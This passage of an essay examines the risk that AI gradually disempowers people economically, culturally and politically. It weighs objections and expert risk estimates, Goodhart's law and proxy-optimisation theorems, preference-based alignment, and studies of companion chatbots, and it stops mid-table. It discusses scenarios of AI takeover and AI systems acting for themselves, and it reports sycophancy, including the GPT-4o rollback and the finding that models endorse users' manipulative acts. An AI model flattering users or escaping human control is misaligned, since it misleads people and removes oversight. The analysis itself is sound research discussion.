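Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. They might live on dividends or a basic income while most economic activity goes into building computing infrastructure for purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for human customers because other business pays better.

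In the example of the two groups, the slower-growing group is relatively disempowered after 50 years. Its members who rent their homes could become absolutely disempowered if they have to pay the rising price of land.

Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative kind as an enormous loss, because humanity would no longer decide how most resources are used. This matters a great deal to anyone with ambitions for the distant future, but much less to someone who mainly wants good friends, satisfying work and neighbours who speak her language, since she could have all of these in a small part of a vast economy. Her main reason to worry is that people with little influence may be unable to keep even that small part.

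The same distinction applies to the state. A relatively disempowered public might still vote and enjoy low crime and efficient services, while AI systems write most of the laws and politicians rely on them to explain what the laws say. In the absolute version, people can't understand the rules they live under or do anything to change them, and the state treats the public as a nuisance.

### Culture without human hosts

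Kulveit and colleagues think culture has depended on people in much the same way as the economy has, though it may seem safer because people don't need to be efficient to enjoy a song or keep a custom. They use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices, values and art, and study how it evolves. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling quarrels spread when people copy them. Some beliefs and practices spread because they benefit those who adopt them, while others spread like parasites, by exploiting weaknesses in human psychology or forcing people to take part.

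Useful and harmful practices have both needed people to pass them on, and this has limited how harmful they could become. A useful practice often spread further because the community that had it did well, while a very destructive one tended to disappear when its community lost out to others. A practice that killed everyone who followed it would soon have no one left to pass it on, but one that injured them could persist. Foot-binding lasted for centuries because mothers who had suffered it could still raise daughters and bind their feet in turn.

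AI could remove this limit because it can make culture, spread it and select which parts survive. AI systems already write songs, stories and essays, and suggest phrases to human writers. They also talk with people, and may increasingly exchange material with each other. Their output often ends up in the training data of later systems. Songs, ideas and habits that are easy for AI systems to process and reproduce could therefore become more common whether or not they benefit people.

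Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is quite weak evidence, because so far human choices still seem to decide what survives. People spread the Sydney conversations because they found them fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent the behaviour.

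AI could also speed up cultural change. A company can test thousands of versions of a story or an advertisement and keep those that hold people's attention longest. The same methods could produce more compelling conspiracy theories, or ideologies that are very good at winning converts but harm them. Societies slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues call this wariness "cultural antibodies", and fear that new dangers would arrive too fast for people to develop it.

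People might welcome many of the changes. Most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from others, and an AI companion can supply something like it at any hour. Once many people use AI to take part in conversation and entertainment, those who refuse may be left out. Students stayed on TikTok for a similar reason, because everyone else did. A lonely man may gain a good deal from an AI companion, but if his neighbours all have one too, fewer of them will visit him.

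Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways, they say, these cultures are more vibrant than ever. Artists have better tools and combine traditional methods with modern ones, digital media spread cultural knowledge further, and tribes are more closely connected. Yet these cultures have little influence within the states around them. Human culture could end up in a similar position, with people making remarkable work at the margins of a mostly machine culture.

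The comparison is useful, but it makes relative disempowerment sound gentler than it was. Settlers and governments took most of Indigenous peoples' land, and many schools punished Indigenous children for speaking their own languages, so these peoples did not lose their position simply because others produced more culture. Many of those languages now have few young speakers, and better digital tools have not reversed this. The history also fits the test of land and energy, because having a smaller share of power did the most harm when it left people unable to defend their territory and their children.

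In the most extreme outcome, AI systems would make most culture for one another, and people could neither follow it nor benefit from it. An ideology hostile to people could then last even if no human believed in it.

This part of the argument depends heavily on the economic part. Running AI systems costs money, so as long as people provide that money, a form of culture that ruins its audience risks losing its funding. Such culture could keep its funding if AI systems controlled their own resources, or if the people paying were not the people harmed. The second condition is already common, as when advertisers pay for an app that wastes its users' evenings. People may therefore lose some of their power over culture long before AI systems are economically independent.

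AI could also hide the loss of a tradition. When the last members of a village choir stop singing, their neighbours notice the silence, and a few may decide to revive the tradition. If an AI system keeps performing the songs, and even writes new ones in the same style, the villagers may not notice the loss until nobody knows how to sing them.

### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can pass between the economy, governments and culture whether it is good or bad for people, so governments might not restrain the economy, and culture might not restrain governments. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have similar reasons to lobby against restrictions and to persuade the public that replacement was normal. If they succeeded, they would make more money, which they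 could use to gain more influence.

Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If it also restricts harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what people see and hear at a time when they have fewer ways to resist it.

A basic income could also set traditions against each other. On Wiblin's 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud predicted that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by winning more money for their own group. The government would then have to judge which ways of life deserved support, he said, and each group would have a reason to argue that the others deserved less. Today two language communities in the same city can both prosper from their members' work, but if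 both lived on a fixed public budget, every new class for one would leave less for the other. Duvenaud concedes that this might not follow if people could win a larger total to share.

### Owners, voters and AI advisers

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control, and why AI wouldn't have many human owners who kept one another in check. He noted that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit harmless individuals. He also doubted that AI systems in China and America would work together against people.

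Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these objections in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and replies that the paper doesn't assume any such cooperation. The trouble comes from competition, because an owner who wants to approve every decision will lose to one who gives an AI system a goal and leaves it alone. Before long, most owners understand little of what their systems do, and many systems act for themselves.

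Mowshowitz is right about what the paper assumes, but his reply doesn't fully answer the point about ownership. Shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers they have never met, and they still receive dividends. People would become poor only if they lost their income as well as day-to-day control.

When Wiblin raised the same objection, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings, too, once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Duvenaud fears that if people owned a vast machine economy but neither ran nor understood it, nobody might respect their property rights. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they wouldn't keep at least a small income forever.

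His examples support relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. By his own account, the aristocrats became only a little poorer, and modern monarchs live very comfortably. But both groups lost power to people who had much in common with them, and machines might have less in common with us.

Voters could also insist on protecting themselves. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This is good evidence that a group can keep its benefits after its members stop being economically useful. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone stopped being economically useful at once, because pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old too.

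Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human control and then fail to deliver it, because a country that held back on AI would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries restrict AI and others don't, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least say. Duvenaud also thinks governments would find mass protest harder to tolerate if 30% or 40% of people had no job to go to and could block roads all day. Wiblin pointed out that these people would also have more time than ever for politics, and AI systems to help them. Duvenaud replied that this was why governments would take away their freedoms. Some governments might well do so, but others might give such determined voters much of what they wanted.

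A third reason for hope is that people will have good advice from AI. An AI loyal to its user and wiser than any human expert could warn of the danger early and suggest ways to avoid it. Duvenaud thinks AI advisers could make politicians better at representing people, at least in the short run. Mowshowitz says asking a trustworthy and very capable AI how to prevent disempowerment "could work", though he wouldn't make it the main plan, because people might already have taken irreversible steps.

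Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals, but they do not think that loyal AI systems are enough. In Alexander's fish farming example, a perfectly loyal adviser would correctly tell each farmer that he would earn more with his filter off. Better advice would save the lake only if the advisers could also negotiate an agreement that every farmer had to keep. AI might make such agreements easier to reach and enforce, a possibility to which Kulveit and colleagues arguably give too little attention.

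### What experts think the chances are

Nobody can calculate the probability of these outcomes from past cases, because no society has gone through anything similar. The available estimates are experts' judgements, often about different events.

In late 2025, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from "competitive dynamics" at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Even in a scenario with practical safeguards, the panel still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for two other risks, inequality and unemployment,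 and the concentration of power.

These results show that many specialists take competition seriously, but they are weak evidence of whether it will wear down friendship or tradition. The survey defined competitive dynamics as companies and states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or vast harm to something intangible such as democracy, so two experts who gave the same number may have imagined very different events. Five years is also short for a gradual process. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated estimates of how often such events happen.

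Longer-term estimates vary widely. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, with the loss of control most likely in the 2030s.

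Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, which is broader than extinction or gradual disempowerment alone. He thinks the most likely path is some gradual loss of influence followed by a faster takeover or a failure to control AI. He describes himself as an amateur in the history and economics that the question involves.

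Duvenaud's estimate of the risk of doom depends heavily on his values. Wiblin asked what it would be if Duvenaud thought a lively future full of competing intelligent beings was good, even if they did things he now finds ugly. Duvenaud said 5% or 10%, with the remaining risk coming mainly from a stable world power that imposed the wrong values on everyone. He counts a world that replaces people with more competitive beings as doom, even if those beings are fairly interesting, because he cares about what happens to his family and the rest of humanity.

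## What happens when AI is optimised for what can be measured?

AI could also erode these goods without competing with anyone, by doing well at a task that people have defined badly. Suppose a housing association wants its elderly tenants to be less lonely. Loneliness is hard to observe, so the association buys an AI system that maximises the number of conversations each tenant has. The system could raise this number by ringing every tenant itself, ten times a day. The number of conversations is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want.

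In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law more widely, to mean that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before the association set its target, tenants who talked more were probably less lonely, because they mostly talked with friends. Once the automated calls began, more talking was no longer a sign that a tenant was less lonely.

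### Getting what you measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a whole society with this problem in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He compared persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can get better at persuasion by trying thousands of messages and seeing which ones win votes. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide well, because nobody can quickly measure whether he did. Similarly, raising people's reported life satisfaction is easier than helping them live good lives.

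Organisations already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this preference because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Police forces might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. But as the economy became more complex, they would have to hand this job to AI systems too, and those systems would also be pursuing something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

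*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply by a sceptical reader, identifies as a central assumption that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. That assumption has become less certain since 2019. Language models learn from human writing, so a model can discuss with Bob what kind of society he wants, even though nobody has defined a score for doing this well. But companies then adjust these models using people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings are only a proxy for the quality of the answers.

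In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. This is a case of Goodhart's law and of the early stage in Christiano's story, when people can still see the failure and correct it.

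### A theorem about what proxies leave out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimising an incomplete proxy can do severe harm. In its model, a person cares about $L$ features of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited and every feature uses some of them. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only $J < L$ of the features, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy score.

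The first theorem concerns a robot that eventually reaches a final state $s^*$. If $b_k$ is the lowest possible level of feature $k$, then for every feature the proxy omits:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

To prove this, suppose the proxy omits friendship, and the robot has stopped while friendship is still above its minimum. The robot could then raise its score by moving a little time from friendship to something the proxy counts, so it had not yet reached its best state. The robot would do this even without having the goal of reducing friendship.

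The first theorem does not by itself imply disaster, because a minimum can be tolerable. The second theorem implies that, under two conditions, the result will be worse than any given level of wellbeing. The first condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is plausible if each feature matters less, relative to the resources it requires, the more of it people have. The second condition is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Companionship may not meet this condition if the tenants' children will visit every Sunday whatever the robot does, because the visits limit how lonely the tenants can become.

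In a related result from 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that large bonuses for the tasks an employer can measure may draw employees' effort away from their other tasks. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has less reason to encourage curiosity.

The theorem is more of a warning about unchecked optimisation than a forecast. Real companies have to obey laws and keep customers, and few pursue one fixed target forever. Its assumption that every feature uses up resources is also too strong. A café that sells more coffee may give neighbours more chances to meet at no extra cost, in which case the owner gains nothing by weakening their friendships.

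Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot leave everything outside its proxy as it was. Any rise in the score would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other is for the person to keep changing the proxy. At each step the person chooses the features with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the extra utility $U$ they bring relative to the resources $C$ they use:

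$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

As friendship gets scarcer, each small change in it matters more to people, until it belongs in the proxy and the robot starts to restore it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy in this way brings steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

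The second remedy works only if someone notices which good has become scarce. A tenant would know within weeks that she had lost touch with a friend. It is much harder to see a language weaken over thirty years, and by the time the decline became obvious, there might be too few speakers left to restore it.

### When abundance is enough

Suppose a town divides 100 units of effort among medical care, housing, friendship and local traditions, and can measure only the first two. Each good yields the square root of the effort that goes into it, so extra effort brings less and less. If welfare is the sum of the four, then:

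$$W = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{d}$$

An even split puts 25 units into each good, so welfare is $4 \times 5 = 20$. An AI system that maximises only the measured goods puts 50 units into each of them and nothing into the others. Welfare falls to $2 \times \sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply almost the same arithmetic to a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they include only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, welfare rises at first, then falls once the losses in diversity and wellbeing outweigh the gains in revenue and engagement.

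Now suppose AI gives the town four times as much effort to spend. Even if the system still ignores friendship and tradition, welfare is 28.3, above the original 20. Doubling the effort would have brought welfare back to 20. The town's residents have gained overall, although an even split of the 400 units would give them 40.

If welfare is instead the product of the four amounts of effort, each good is useless without the others. An even split of 100 units then gives welfare of $25^4$, or 390,625. Under the proxy, two of the amounts are zero, so welfare stays at zero however much total effort increases.

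That case is extreme, because people rarely lose all of a good. Suppose some friendship and tradition survive whatever the system does. The table shows how much effort the town would need for proxy optimisation to match the original even split, if welfare is the product:

| Effort that stays in each unmeasured good | Total effort needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 1,252 |
| 5 | 260 |
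| 25 | 100 |

With one unit left in each unmeasured good, the town needs to become about 12.5 times as productive to make up for the rest of the loss. With five units left, it needs to become only 2.6 times as productive. Abundance can therefore make up for the loss if the measured goods are good substitutes for the unmeasured ones, or if something keeps the unmeasured ones from shrinking too far. Nobody knows how well medical care or housing substitutes for friendship, so it would be unwise to rely on substitution. Protecting a modest minimum of each unmeasured good is safer, and in this example it achieves more than a large rise in productivity.

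### When people adopt the measure as their own

The people in this town still want friendship, even if the system doesn't account for it. But the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that people's own aims may change to match the measure, which he calls value capture. Someone whose values are rich and hard to state enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and the simpler version comes to dominate their thinking. For example, a woman buys a step counter to improve her health and ends up walking in circles at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. A student who loved history comes to care mainly about his grades.

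Updating the proxy could fail if people come to want the score itself, which is called value capture. Under Goodhart's law, people can tell that a high score has not given them what they wanted, but once they want the score, they have no reason to complain. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) summarises Nguyen's argument that a metric may describe what someone values now but stops that value from developing, because people work to improve the number instead of asking what they care about. This resembles how people adapt to losing a good, except that here the measurement itself changes their tastes.

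Simple measures can also help. A man who notices that he has phoned his mother only twice this year may start phoning her more. Nguyen thinks the simple goals in games are often good for people, because players can take up a goal for an evening and then drop it. A measure is less likely to capture someone who would stop using it once it was no longer useful. It is easier to stop using a step counter than a score that an employer, school or AI assistant uses every day.

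### Can machines learn values from behaviour?

AI developers could avoid some of these problems if their systems learned what people really value. The usual method is to show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and train the system to produce more answers like the ones they chose. This borrows from the economic theory of revealed preference, in which people's choices show what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, calls the wider approach "preferentist" and criticises its dominance of the field.

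For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They also classed 53% as treating values as fixed, but pairs of readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time, so that figure is unreliable. Readers agreed around 86% of the time about preferences. Even so, the 82% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the papers were chosen for citing any of four influential works, three of which have titles about learning from human preferences or feedback.

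Schmer-Galunder, an anthropologist, argues that behaviour is often a poor guide to values. One of her examples comes from Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet much of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that was clearly going to lose. Someone who saw only the bets would think he was foolish, but Geertz concluded that the betting was mostly about loyalty to allies and saving face.

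Another example is gift-giving. The sociologist Marcel Mauss argued that people should return a gift, but not straight away. If a woman brings her neighbour a jar of jam and he immediately hands her something of equal value, he has turned the gift into a trade. A system that treated the delay as inefficiency and reminded him to repay her the same afternoon would damage the exchange of gifts between them.

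These examples show that behaviour needs interpreting, but not that a machine couldn't interpret it. A system that knew about the bettor's family and village politics might understand his bets quite well. Schmer-Galunder also objects to making values into targets at all, and this objection would apply even to a machine that understood everything. An optimiser maximises its target, but many values have a right amount. Courage, for example, doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible. A designer could give a system a target that peaks at the right amount, but someone would have to know that amount for each person and occasion. The anthropologists' method is to live with people for one to three years, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical for AI.

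Choices can also mislead when a person has no preference between the options. The woman undecided between nursing and the violin must still pick one, and a system trained on her choice may rank it as the one she values more. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data cannot reveal people's values in such cases, and that collecting more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

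AI systems can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying people's stated preferences, a system that respects their choices looks the same as one that has quietly shaped them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considered using only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would remove many mistakes, but well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others, so Gabriel thought further limits might be necessary.

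The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the use of preferences in a reply that Gardels relays in *Human-Compatible AI*. He says that nobody he knows in the field wants to install one universal set of values. He proposes that machines learn a separate model of the life each person would prefer, and treat their predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He uses "preferences" to mean how desirable people find anything, "from pizza to paradise", so the bettor's loyalty and the neighbour's wish to give a proper gift both count. An action that affected only one society would follow that society's values, and one that affected several would require trade-offs, as it would if a human institution decided.

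In his reply, Russell answers the charge that preferences leave out anything that isn't selfish or material, but he does not say where the data will come from. What people choose alone can differ from what they want together, as it did in the TikTok experiment, where researchers learned what people wanted together only by asking them. The critics are therefore right about the behaviour that companies usually record, mostly clicks and ratings from one person at a time, but their case is weaker against preferences in Russell's broad sense.

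### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), including Duvenaud, argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator wants the wrong thing. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the platform records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users and investors see it as quarterly revenue. The researchers propose full-stack alignment, which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value, at the same time.

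Edelman and colleagues think this requires "thick models of value". A list of preferences records that someone chose work over her family but not whether she was ambitious or under pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" do not settle whether helping a student means giving her the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model would record why people hold a value and how it relates to others, for instance that someone cares about her health so that she can be there for her children. It would also separate values from passing fads, addictions and political slogans. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say.

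One working example is Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, and people may say they would try to be kind, supportive or compassionate. Asking for their preferences would instead split them into those who want ChatGPT to recommend an abortion and those who do not.

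This may reveal agreement that slogans hide, but it can also make people seem to agree when they don't, since two people can both want a compassionate answer and still disagree completely about what the girl should do. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that after a long interview with a language model, it is hard to tell a person's own views from suggestions they accepted.

Someone also has to decide which desires count as values. Edelman and colleagues contrast love and community with fads and addictions, and few people would object to those examples. But parents in the 1950s might have called rock music a fad, and some of their children built lives around it. Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Even if the approach worked, a company could turn a careful description of friendship into a score and maximise it, which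 would bring back the problem the description was meant to solve.

### What chatbots do to loneliness

Researchers so far have more direct evidence about friendship than about the other goods, and some of it is encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study of college students, those assigned a companion app designed for wellness reported better emotional and general wellbeing than those without it.

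Comparing an AI companion with a stranger sets a low standard for friendship, though. In another study in the same review, people who texted daily with a randomly chosen human peer became less lonely than those who texted with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. But a peer can also introduce someone to other people, which a chatbot usually can't do.

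In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may have different effects.

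On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they cannot say whether ChatGPT or something else, such as holidays or the season, caused either change.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day did worse on all four outcomes. The regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, -0.05 for socialising with people, 0.10 for emotional dependence on the chatbot and 0.04 for problematic use. These associations are small, and initial loneliness predicted final loneliness far better than daily use did. Nobody was assigned to heavy use, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer.

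Fang and colleagues did randomise the type of chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either of the two voice versions ended up a little less lonely than those who typed (coefficients of -0.04 and -0.03), and less dependent on the chatbot. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users. But people with the expressive voice also used the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people with equal use undoes part of the randomisation.

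Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for, slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence. This mixed result doesn't fit well with the idea that intimate talk with machines is the main danger.

A smaller trial did include people without a companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. This is weak evidence that companions are harmless, because the trial was too small to detect small effects and devoted users spend much more than ten minutes a day.

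For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with others. Yet few participants had been using ChatGPT as a companion. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI socially.

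This is the strongest evidence here that AI can displace human contact, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI. It also suggests the displacement can happen through ordinary tasks. An employee who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet has one less reason to visit a colleague's desk, and that visit might have led to lunch together. Still, participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made an effort to see people because they expected to benefit. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the extra contact would have lasted.

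Evidence over longer periods is mostly observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts lower wellbeing, and links this to less interaction with people. This could be both because lonely people may turn to companions and because companions may then take the place of people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), reviewing earlier work, finds that companions can ease loneliness in the moment, but that heavy and dependent use can make it worse, particularly for people who already lack human support.

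If both findings are right, a product could help its users every evening and still leave them lonelier after a year. A company that measured success by how users felt after each conversation would see only the benefit.

The trials also changed the habits of scattered individuals whose friends carried on as before. As with TikTok, the effect might be different if whole groups of friends stopped together. Researchers could test this by asking students in half of a university's halls of residence to give up AI and comparing them with the rest after a term.

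### Flattery and quarrels

Friendships also depend on people making up after a quarrel, and a flattering adviser can make this less likely. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

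The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Those ratings are an example of the proxy problem. Training a model on them would produce advice that users liked but that left them worse at getting on with other people. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do, and some may still have apologised the next day. Flattery is also easier to fix than loneliness, since developers can train a model to mention the other person's side. Whether they do depends partly on whether users stay with a model that tells them they were wrong.

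### Does AI make writing more alike?

Cultures can lose variety without losing any single tradition if people's writing slowly becomes more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects connected to their own culture, some with AI suggestions as they typed and some without. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, changing both what they described and how they described it. The suggestions also saved the American participants more time than they saved the Indian participants.

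The Indian writers could reject any suggestion, and nobody set out to make them sound American. Each accepted phrase saved a little effort, much as each Montreal family gained a little by choosing an English school. But the experiment is small and covers a few short tasks, so it cannot show whether people keep the new style when they write without AI.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar loss alongside a benefit. About 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could ask an AI system for ideas. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Someone who read a hundred stories might therefore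 prefer the unaided ones, even though a reader of just one would be better off with AI.

These effects could build up if AI systems learn from writing that earlier systems helped to produce. Schmer-Galunder cites research in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text gradually lost the variety of the original. She compares this to what happened in eighteenth-century Germany when foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees. Timber production rose, but the new forests lacked the undergrowth that had kept the soil healthy, and the damage became obvious only generations later.

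Her comparison is a good reason to keep watching for slow effects, but it is not evidence that they are happening. Developers can keep training on human writing, and they can build systems that suggest Indian phrases to Indian writers. A bigger concern is that the usual measures would not show the loss. A company can easily measure how many suggestions people accept and how much time they save, but it would have to compare many people's writing over several years to see that it had begun to sound the same.

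## Will people pay to keep humans involved?

Commercial pressure could also favour keeping humans involved, if enough customers will pay extra to deal with a person. A café that replaced its baristas with machines would then lose business to one that kept them. The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that something like this will happen across much of the economy. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend more in what he calls the relational sector, which consists of goods and services valued partly because a human provides them. He has in mind nurses, teachers, therapists, waiters and tailors as well as artists.

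Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making and tried to run its shops with fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and "great seats" had led more customers to stay. This is weak evidence for Imas's idea, because shops can offer comfortable seats without more baristas, and better machines might also have kept the customers.

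### Two reasons why human services could grow

In 1900 about 40% of American workers worked in farming, and fewer than 2% do now. As food became cheaper, Americans spent a smaller share of their income on it and more on manufactured goods and later services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap, as farm machinery did with wheat.

William Baumol and William Bowen offered one explanation for such shifts in the 1960s, when they wrote about the finances of the performing arts. A half-hour string quartet takes two hours of musicians' labour, as it did in Schubert's day. Suppose a factory worker could once sew one shirt an hour and can now sew ten, and factory pay has risen to match. Musicians must now earn about as much as factory workers, or they will leave for the factory. A performance that once cost as much as two shirts now costs as much as twenty.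 Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If audiences keep coming despite the price, concerts take up a growing share of all spending.

A change in relative prices can shift spending even if nobody wants more music than before. The income effect would also shift spending, even if the relative price of concerts and shirts stayed the same. A woman whose income rises tenfold will not want ten times as many shirts, but she may want violin lessons and a doctor who has time to talk.

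Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model with both effects and estimated it from household data in the United States and India and from the postwar history of 39 countries. By Imas's account, they attribute over 75% of the historical shift between sectors to income effects. jrosenthalkay (2025), in *Some notes on nonhomothetic CES demand*, sets out the type of demand they use. For two kinds of goods, with simpler letters, it implies:

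$$\frac{S_H}{S_M} = a\left(\frac{P_H}{P_M}\right)^{1-s} Y^{\,\eta}$$

$S_H$ and $S_M$ are spending on human services and machine-made goods, $P_H$ and $P_M$ are their prices, $Y$ is how well off people are overall, and $a$ is a constant. Baumol's cost disease works through the prices. If human services become ten times as expensive relative to machine-made goods and the elasticity of substitution $s$ is 0.5, the ratio of spending on human services to spending on machine-made goods roughly triples. If $s$ is 1.5, that ratio falls to about a third of its original level, because customers switch to machine-made goods. The income effect works through $\eta$, which is positive if people favour human services more as they get richer.

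Imas relies mainly on the income effect, so the most important number for his argument is the income elasticity of demand for human services, the percentage by which spending on them rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on human services, and their income then grows tenfold:

| Income elasticity | Spending on human services grows | Share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
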